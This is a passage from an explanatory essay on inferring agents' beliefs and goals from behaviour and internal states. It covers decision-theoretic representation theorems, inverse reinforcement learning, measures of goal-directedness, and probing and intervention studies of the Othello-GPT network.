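so c is 0.25. As Elliott notes, both Ramsey's theorem and a later one by Leonard Savage (1954) single out one credence function, and fix the utilities except for their zero and unit. But someone has to describe the bets to the woman in words she understands. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, report that Davidson dismissed Ramsey's method for this reason, since a radical interpreter does not yet know the woman's language.

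### A pound in the rain

Suppose a man is indifferent between receiving 1 pound if it rains tomorrow and receiving 1 pound if it stays dry. The obvious reading is that he has credence 0.5 in rain and values the pound equally in either case. But he may walk to work on dry days and need the bus on wet ones, so that a pound is worth three times as much to him in the rain. His indifference then fits a credence of only 0.25 in rain, since

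0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

Offering him different sums does not help. If each extra pound is worth as much to him as the one before, he will prefer 2 pounds in the rain to 1 pound in the dry on both readings. In general, an interpreter can multiply the utility of everything that happens in a state by some positive number, divide the credence in that state by the same number, and rescale the credences so they add up to 1. This multiplies every expected utility by the same factor, so the man's choices stay the same.

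Savage's theorem yields a single credence function because he assumes that each outcome has the same utility in every state. This assumption excludes the second reading. He could instead treat "a pound on a wet day" and "a pound on a dry day" as different outcomes. But his theorem also requires constant acts, options that yield the same outcome in every state, and no option can yield a pound on a wet day if the day is dry.

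Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that the choices also fit a belief function that is not a probability at all. Let p be the credences that a representation theorem delivers, and define

b(s) = 9p(s) + 1.

This function, b, runs from 1 for what the agent rules out to 10 for what she is certain of. If p gives rain and dry weather 0.5 each, b gives them 5.5 each, which adds up to 11, more than the 10 it gives to certainty. An agent with these strengths of belief would choose badly if she maximized the sum of b(s) × u(s). Suppose she instead ranks options by that sum minus the sum of u(s). The result is always 9 times the expected utility under p, so she makes exactly the same choices as someone who has credences p and maximizes expected utility.

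On one reading of the man and his pound, he thinks rain is less likely than dry weather, and on the other he does not. So b and p cannot be two ways of describing the same state of mind, as Fahrenheit and Celsius are two ways of describing the same temperature.

Even if only one pair of credences and utilities fitted an agent's preferences, it would not follow that she had them. She might choose by looking up each case in a long table. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson cite Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), who argue that a representation theorem shows only that someone can be represented as having certain degrees of belief. An interpretationist will answer that having beliefs and desires is just fitting such a representation. On that view, it matters how many representations fit.

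### Karla and her football team

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem gives a radical interpreter what she needs. Lewis and Davidson both admired a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The conditions on her preferences are fairly mild, but her preferences determine only the product of each proposition's credence and utility.

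Suppose Karla supports a football team, and that an interpreter has two readings of her attitudes to its next match:

| News | Credence, reading A | Utility, reading A | Credence, reading B | Utility, reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| The team draws | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The team loses | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

For each result, credence times utility is the same on both readings (0.6 for a win, 0 for a draw and −0.6 for a defeat). The utility of "the team wins or draws" is the average of the utilities of a win and a draw, weighted by credence, which is about 0.86 on reading A and 0.71 on reading B. So on both readings Karla likes this news less than a win and more than a draw. The readings also agree on how she ranks every other combination of results. But she thinks a draw is more likely than a win on reading A and less likely on reading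 B, where she also dreads defeat much more.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter can reverse Karla's ranking in this way for any two logically independent propositions, unless the product of credence and utility is close to zero for one of them. This is also a problem for Davidson's interpreter, who needs to know which sentences Karla holds true. If one reading gives two sentences credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and another swaps them, a threshold of 0.5 does not determine which sentence Karla holds true. Lewis's preference for natural contents does not decide between the readings either, because neither credence function is more natural than the other.

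Jeffrey's theory does give a unique ranking of Karla's beliefs if there is no limit to how good things could get, so that for any prospect, there is another she likes better. But few people would accept this as a condition of having beliefs. Savage's stronger conditions have a similar problem. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu (2018) reduced the number of constant acts his theorem needs to two, but Karla would still need a preference about an act with the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity survives another 200,000 years. Ordinary people lack such preferences, so they would have no beliefs if belief required them.

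Other theorists start with more evidence. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions the agent is more confident in, and Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might rather learn that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine than that if dinner is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice of dinner reveals which conditional the person prefers. To use either kind of evidence, the interpreter would already have to know facts about the agent's mind that she was supposed to discover.

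### What Lewis relied on instead

Elliott replies that Lewis never meant to use a theorem to derive Karl's attitudes from his preferences. Elliott distinguishes what a decision theory requires of an agent from what a theorem about that theory requires. An agent conforms to Jeffrey's theory if at least one pair of credences and utilities would produce her preferences. The theorems need stronger conditions, which matter only to someone who wants to determine beliefs and desires from preferences alone.

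On Elliott's account, Lewis relies on how Karl would respond to evidence. Let P be a credence function, U a utility function, and P(·|e) the credences that result from P on learning e. A state of Karl's counts as having the content ⟨P, U⟩ only if, for any evidence e he might receive, he would go into a state with the content ⟨P(·|e), U⟩ and then do what maximizes expected utility according to those credences and utilities. The interpreter therefore has to consider how Karl would behave after evidence he never receives.

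This gives her much more to check, but it does not show which reading of the man and his pound is correct. Suppose he sees dark clouds, which he thinks are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. On the first reading, his credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and he compares 0.75 with 0.25. On the second, it rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and he compares 0.5 × 3 with 0.5 × 1. Either way, the bet on rain is now worth three times as much to him as the bet on dry weather.

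Lewis expected this kind of result and relied on charity to choose between readings that fit equally well. If it has rained on half the days of the man's life and he owns a bus pass, the first reading is better. Elliott's defence therefore frees Lewis's theory from the theorems but leaves it heavily dependent on charity, whose rules Lewis only sketched.

Elliott also denies that choices reveal preferences directly. Suppose Karl is cycling along a path when another cyclist comes towards him in the same lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other rider go round him, and his last is to stop. An experimenter might try to confirm that Karl prefers carrying on to stopping by preventing him from changing lanes. But once Karl finds he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other rider can't either, and stop. Removing an option can change what an agent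 believes, which is also a problem for anyone who measures a language model's preferences by varying its options.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to find out what goal an observed agent is pursuing. They usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function gives a number for each step. A policy, written π, specifies which action to take in each state. The agent's return is the total of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

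r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function and train a system to find a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal, or nearly so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), who introduced algorithms for this task, noted that it always has a trivial solution. If every step pays the same reward c, the return of every policy is

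c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ),

so every policy is optimal. However a robot behaves, its behaviour is optimal if nothing makes any difference to it.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policies are optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard both this and adding a constant to all rewards as unproblematic, since the order of preference stays the same. But adding a constant can change which policies are optimal if the agent can end the task early, because a robot that earns an extra point for every step it continues has a reason not to finish.

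Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell (1999) identified a less obvious change. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, within some limits, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, the additions cancel except for one term:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

This amount depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. Suppose Φ increases as a delivery robot gets closer to the loading bay. The original reward function rewards only deliveries, while the new one also rewards the robot for approaching the bay and penalizes it for moving away. Both functions have the same optimal policies, whatever the building is like. One could say that they describe the same goal, because they rank complete sequences of events from a given starting state in the same order and differ only in when the robot is rewarded.

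More observation can remove other ambiguities. A robot that always turns left at a junction may be seeking what is on the left or avoiding what is on the right, and an experimenter can test which by opening a third corridor. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that such ambiguities disappear entirely if the experimenter can observe optimal policies in environments with every possible set of transition probabilities.

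Many researchers exclude the constant reward by assuming that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes random mistakes but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Under this assumption, an agent with a constant reward would act at random, so orderly behaviour is evidence that it has some other reward. But human mistakes are often systematic, and researchers who assume they are random can mistake them for preferences. For example, they would infer that someone who forgets her umbrella every morning likes getting wet.

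### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann allow for any kind of irrationality. They treat a subject as a combination of a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy:

π = p(R).

The planner contains all the subject's skill, biases and mistakes. The argument concerns machines that try to learn what humans want, but it applies equally to humans trying to learn a machine's goals.

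Suppose the interpreter already knows the whole policy, so that she can predict everything the subject would do. For any reward function at all, some planner would turn it into that policy, such as a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same actions. The policy alone therefore does not rule out a single reward function. For example, a strong chess player's moves fit all of these descriptions:

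| Planner | Reward | Description of the player |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rational | Winning | She wants to win and plays well. |
| Indifferent: produces these moves whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and simply plays like this. |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she would make, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly these moves. |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she would make, 0 for any other | She hates exactly these moves and always does what she hates most. |
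| The mostly rational planner, reversed | Losing | She wants to lose and is terrible at it. |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planners belong to what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. An assistant that acted on the wrong description could do serious harm. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), they point out that if the assistant cannot narrow down the reward, any policy it follows will, under some reward function, fall short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst mistake could.

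The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument runs as follows, where c is a small number that covers a few extra lines of code:

1. A program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy by applying one to the other. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c, and no pair that fits the policy is much simpler than the policy itself.
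2. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate pair. So K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c.
3. Therefore the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit the policy.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. So "wants to lose and is terrible at it" is about as simple as "wants to win and plays well".

This shows that simplicity does not favour the sensible description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that simplicity counts against that description, because it has to contain information that the policy lacks, namely which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to include the size of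 the effect for each good. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and even change their own minds. These findings are reasonable evidence, though not proof, that the sensible description is complicated.

The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that any reasonable language can briefly express steps such as "take the option with the highest reward", although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but probably not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

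In practice, an interpreter has seen only part of the policy. Assuming that the chess player wants to win helps to predict her future moves, but the same predictions follow from assuming that she wants to lose and will choose the worst way to do so. Successful predictions therefore cannot show that she wants to win.

### Two replies

People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that nobody could have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Suppose a chess grandmaster makes a weak move. If he is playing for a large prize, it is probably a mistake, but if he is playing his young daughter, he may want her to win. An observer judges the two cases differently because she already knows roughly what matters to people.

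Normative assumptions play much the same role as the principle of charity, and there is the same question about whether they apply to machines. An interpreter might replace some of them with facts about training. If engineers have rewarded a system for winning in millions of games, it seems far-fetched to say that it wants to lose but chooses moves that work against that goal. But that judgement also assumes something about what kinds of planner training tends to produce.

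The other reply is to look inside the agent. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to let Bob win in order to seduce him, and have concluded from his manner that he does have them.

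An interpreter who could read Alice's algorithm would know which goal she had, even though the call itself fits both. In one version of the algorithm, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the interpreter would be relying on variable names such as "Bob's behaviour" and "chance of winning". Armstrong and Mindermann note that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the states of a brain or a trained network have no names.

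### Recovering a model of the world from a policy

An interpreter who already knows an agent's goals can learn more from its behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy, together with the goals it is given, determines an approximate model of its environment. They contrast this with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from the policy and the model.

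The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always observes the current one. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from. It receives a goal as input and acts on it without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the store room, then the workshop", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the largest number of steps in any of its sequences. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

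The extraction procedure gives the agent either-or goals and records which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability 0.7, and the interpreter wants to find this number. She can ask the robot to push the closed door 100 times and make it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot has to choose one of these goals at the start, say by going left or right. If k is 20, a competent robot will choose "more than 20", and if k is 95, "at most 95". As she raises k, its choice should switch at around 70, so she can estimate the probability as 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result yields a model of the whole environment.

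If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the door, with n = 101, the error is at most about 0.065 if the agent is perfect and about 0.092 if its failure rate is one half. As long as the failure rate is below one, the error can be made as small as one likes if the agent can handle deep enough goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened only once in 100 pushes, the bound for a perfect agent with n = 101 would be about 0.014, larger than the probability itself (0.01).

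The bound is uninformative when n is 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not limit what the transition probabilities could be. At most, its choices reveal which of two actions is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either is.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about them. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe the whole state and that act partly at random. The new proof also works for less general agents, since it uses only goals that combine two alternatives.

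The procedure uses only the policy, so it would work even on a system whose weights are private. But it recovers how the environment works, which may not be what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues stress that they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. They also suggest a variant in which the agent nearly maximizes its chance of success according to its own model, even if that model is inaccurate. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model within the same error bound. This comes closer to discovering beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

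A radical interpreter would also have to establish several things that the theorem assumes. She needs to know which states the agent distinguishes, and that an input such as "reach the store room" gives it that goal. If the agent systematically misunderstood its instructions, the procedure would produce a false model. She must also know how the agent compares with the best possible agent, which usually requires the model she is trying to extract. The result therefore fits best with systems already trained to understand and follow instructions.

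### Measuring whether a system has goals at all

The greedy planner in the chess example also shows that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a falling stone perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it does and 0 to anything else. Having a goal must therefore mean more than maximizing some utility function if it is to distinguish a chess program from a stone.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, states how much a proposed goal helps. For a single decision, the probability of each action a under the proposed utility function U is proportional to

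exp(β × the expected utility of a).

The number β represents competence. At 0 the system acts at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The measure uses the value of β that predicts the system's actual behaviour best, and compares this prediction with random guessing:

score = the average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/k)],

where k is the number of available actions.

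In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. The proposed utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

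A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, though they note that one could give avoidance a negative score instead. The unsigned measure shows that the mouse's behaviour is systematically related to the cheese, but not whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it.

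When the goal is unknown, the researchers search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. This again risks counting every system as maximizing something, because any system that acts without randomness would get the maximum score if the utility function could depend on the system's own actions. They therefore consider only utility functions of chosen variables other than those actions, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. Another option is to penalize complicated utility functions.

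The choice of variables still affects the result. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a target area and gradually enlarged it. As the task became easier, the agents scored lower for the goal the researchers had set, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the search over utility functions continued to give high scores. The best-scoring goal was narrower than the real one, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the target and so appeared to be pursuing that part alone.

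The measure can also give a high score to a result that the system pursues only as a means. Suppose a system's actions affect a final result only through an intermediate one, as when a robot must collect a key to open a safe. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. This makes goals easier to detect, since a system with aims for next week must also appear somewhat goal-directed tomorrow. But a high score doesn't establish that the robot wants the key for its own sake.

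Other measures answer slightly different questions. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) assign a prior probability to each possible goal, then calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than "just a device". Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) use causes to classify systems as agents or non-agents, without assigning degrees. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining how behaviour changes under interventions, as Kenton's group does, might separate a system's real goals from others that merely accompany them. For example, if the cheese has always been next to a lamp, a mouse seeking the lamp and a mouse seeking the cheese will get the same score until someone moves the lamp.

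## What makes an internal state a representation of something

An interpreter would have to know what the variables in Alice's poker algorithm stand for to read her goal from it. In a trained network, the interpreter has to work out what each activation stands for, and some activations may not stand for anything.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern of activity inside a network and for the property of the input that the pattern corresponds to. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content. On a map, a blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content. Engineers also call every intermediate activation a "representation", whether or not it stands for anything, so the interpreter needs a way to tell which activations have content.

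### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests for networks that process language. She divides a network at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input s into a list of activations h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. She also fixes a task, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property Z, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if they meet these conditions:

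1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding describes a network that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Perhaps it treats "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation is true only if the network has a state that differs between nouns and verbs, its later layers use that state, and the state can misrepresent a particular word. Carrying information isn't enough to meet the last condition, since smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a stage machine isn't a mistake about fire.

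Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the conditions tie representation to a task. The same state could represent a noun's number when the network completes sentences but not when it translates them, which makes it harder to say anything general about the network. That paper also drops the misrepresentation condition. Chalmers keeps it, but uses it to test theories of content, which fail if they leave no room for error. Experimenters can test directly whether a state carries information and whether the network uses it, but they need a theory of what the state stands for before they can tell when it is wrong.

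### Training a probe

Researchers usually test for information with a probe. Suppose someone wants to know whether a layer carries information about whether a noun is singular or plural. She runs a few thousand sentences through the network, saves the layer's activations at each noun, and labels each noun herself. She then trains a small classifier on most of these examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations,

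score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

and answers "plural" if the score is positive. Finally, she tests it on the examples she held back. If it does well, the information is there in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network and can extract information in more complicated forms.

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the property, such as how common a word is. A flexible probe may also have learned the answers from its training examples while using little information from the network.

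John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) designed control tasks to detect this second problem. The researcher gives the same probe arbitrary labels to learn. For example, she might toss a coin for each word, so that "river" is always A and "table" is always B. The network cannot have represented the results of her coin tosses, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized which word has which label. The measure of interest is

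selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose one probe scores 97% on number and 95% on the coin tosses, and a simpler probe scores 94% and 60%. The simpler probe is less accurate but gives much better evidence, because its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 34 points rather than 2. Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights, or prefer the simplest probe that works.

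Probing still requires labels, even with these checks. Chalmers notes that the researcher must already know the truth about whatever she is probing for. She must also think of the property first, so a probe cannot reveal a concept that has not occurred to her.

### Changing the state

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes, because that information may have no effect on later layers. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the output.

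Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe for number gives all its weight to the first, so w = (1, 0). At the noun in "The keys to the cabinet", the activations are h = (3, 4). One can remove what the probe detects by subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

If the network no longer prefers "are" to "is" as the next word after this information is removed, it was probably using the information. Barez and colleagues caution that removal may also damage other information that shares the same activations. They add that if nothing changes, the network may still use the information, because it may have another copy elsewhere.

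The researcher can also swap in information from another sentence. If the activations at the noun in "The key to the cabinets" are (−2, 5), she can replace the 3 in the first sentence's activations with −2, giving (−2, 4). A switch from "are" to "is" would show that changing this one component is enough to change the verb. She can also add a multiple of w to the activations, which pushes them towards "plural" if the multiple is positive and towards "singular" if it is negative.

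### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Researchers have applied both methods to a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore records where the players put their discs, but not their current colours.

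In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can move, and it received no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

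They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how even this result could mislead. A powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board itself. The comparison with the random network makes this less likely, because some information about the moves survives in a random network too, and a probe with that ability should have done better there. But a random network may also scramble the moves more thoroughly than a trained one.

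The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as a different colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because the network would otherwise have partly undone the change using information they had not altered. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, and counted as errors the moves that appeared in only one of the two lists. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06. The network cannot have memorized which moves go with those boards, because they never occurred in its training.

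These interventions also produce misrepresentation in Harding's sense. The moves in the input imply that a certain disc is white, but a state in the network now represents that disc as black, and the network outputs moves that would be legal if it were black.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this result depended on how the discs were labelled. It trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the best layer, these probes were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

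A little arithmetic shows how the labels can make such a difference. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the colour of a disc is

c = m × t.

Suppose the network stores m and t separately. A linear probe for colour needs a weighted sum, am + bt + k, that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and t are both +1 or both −1, so a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive. Their sum is 2k, so k must be positive. A disc is white when m and t differ, so a − b + k and −a + b + k must both be negative. Their sum is also 2k, so k must be negative. No weighted sum can meet both requirements, even though m and t together determine the colour.

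The distinction between "mine" and "yours" is useful to the network because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes, it has to predict moves for black and white in turn. "Mine" here means only "belonging to whoever moves next", so a rule about trapping "yours" between "mine" works for both players, whereas a rule about colours would need two versions.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's moves just by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The network made an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner this way, and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

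An interpreter's choice of concepts can therefore decide what she finds. If she had tried only linear probes for black and white, she might have decided that Othello-GPT had no representation of the board. The activations carry information about both colours and "mine" and "yours", since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one pair into the other. Interventions based on colours also worked almost as well as those based on "mine" and "yours". The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that a weighted sum of the activations can extract them, which makes them easy for later layers to use, and that some components of the network respond only to one player's moves. Lewis ranked contents by how simply one can define them in terms of physics. For Othello-GPT, the more useful standard seems to be how simply the network's own operations can extract a property, which researchers can measure.

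The network's internal model of the board does not explain everything the network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes a common account, in which the network first updates this model and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may have a shortcut. But altering its model of the board still changed its late moves in the expected way, so it probably uses both the model and a shortcut.

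Later studies have mostly confirmed the board representation. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on a version of the network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with several families of larger language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found further evidence that they learn the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the network's activations to scratch paper that many layers read from and write on. This would explain why changing one layer has some effect but changing several works better.

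*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the probes more strictly by comparing them with guesses based on who last played on a square and how long ago. Such guesses can predict much of the board without following any captures. In this comparison, the evidence that the network tracks the board was strongest for "mine" and "yours". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) warns against concluding too much from this evidence, because a network can make good use of a model it acquired in training without being able to acquire another, such as a model of a game with different rules.

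### The doctored stop sign

The Othello researchers could say when a state was wrong because they had decided in advance what it stood for. Suppose a driverless car's network has a state, D, that becomes active when a stop sign is in view. Someone changes the pixels in a picture of a speed-limit sign too slightly for a human to notice, and D becomes active. D seems to misrepresent the sign, but it would be correct if it stood for "stop sign or image doctored in this way".

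Following Jerry Fodor, philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the rival content joins two conditions with "or". An interpreter can explain away any mistake by adding the circumstances in which it occurs to the state's content. If every mistake is handled this way, no state ever misrepresents anything. Neither probes nor interventions solve the problem. A probe counts the doctored picture as an error only if the researcher has labeled it "not a stop sign". Switching D on makes the car brake whichever content D has, so the intervention doesn't show which content is correct.

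Informational theories hold that a state represents what it carries information about. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein report it, D carries the information that p only if p is certain given D, under suitable background conditions. If one in a hundred activations of D comes from a doctored picture, then

P(stop sign | D) = 0.99, and P(stop sign or doctored picture | D) = 1.

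So D carries only the disjunctive information. Other theorists require only that D make p more likely. On their view, D carries both pieces of information, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer "stop sign".

Dretske's solution was to look at what the state carried information about at the end of a learning period. This suits networks, since engineers know when training ended and can search the training data for doctored pictures. Suppose there were none, and D was active only when there was a stop sign. D would still have carried the information that there was a stop sign or a doctored picture, because "p or q" is certain whenever p is. The interpreter could add a rule that D represents the most specific condition it carried information about. But if all the training photographs were taken in daylight, that condition would be "stop sign in daylight", and D would misrepresent every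 stop sign it detected at night.

On teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, so pumping is the heart's function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects in a similar way. Training strengthened D because D's response to stop signs reduced the network's errors. Doctored pictures contributed nothing to this, so D's function is to indicate stop signs, and it misrepresents the doctored picture. If daylight made no difference to which answers were right, it isn't part of D's content either.

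Harding notes that functions are easier to identify in machines than in animals, because engineers write down the training objective. But many language models go through two or more stages of training with different objectives, and it is unclear which stage determines a state's function. A single objective can also fit several functions. If every stop sign in the training data was a red octagon, D may have the function of indicating red octagons rather than stop signs. D would then still be wrong about the doctored speed-limit sign but right about a red octagonal balloon.

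Teleological theorists disagree about the doctored picture. Harding mentions that a group associated with Karen Neander would usually deny that a state misrepresents when the system is working normally and only its environment is unusual. On their view, D presumably represents something closer to the camera, such as a pattern of pixels that the doctored picture does contain.

On inferential theories, what a state represents depends on what it leads to. When D is active, the car brakes, checks for crossing traffic and expects a junction. These responses make sense if there is a stop sign but not if there is a doctored picture, so the principle of charity favours "stop sign". They would make just as much sense if D meant "place where the law requires a stop". More complex behaviour would provide better evidence. Suppose the car gets closer, recognizes the number on the speed-limit sign, switches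 D off and stops braking. The system would then be correcting D, which is hard to explain if D was right. In a simple classifier that only outputs a label, D has too few consequences to provide this kind of evidence.

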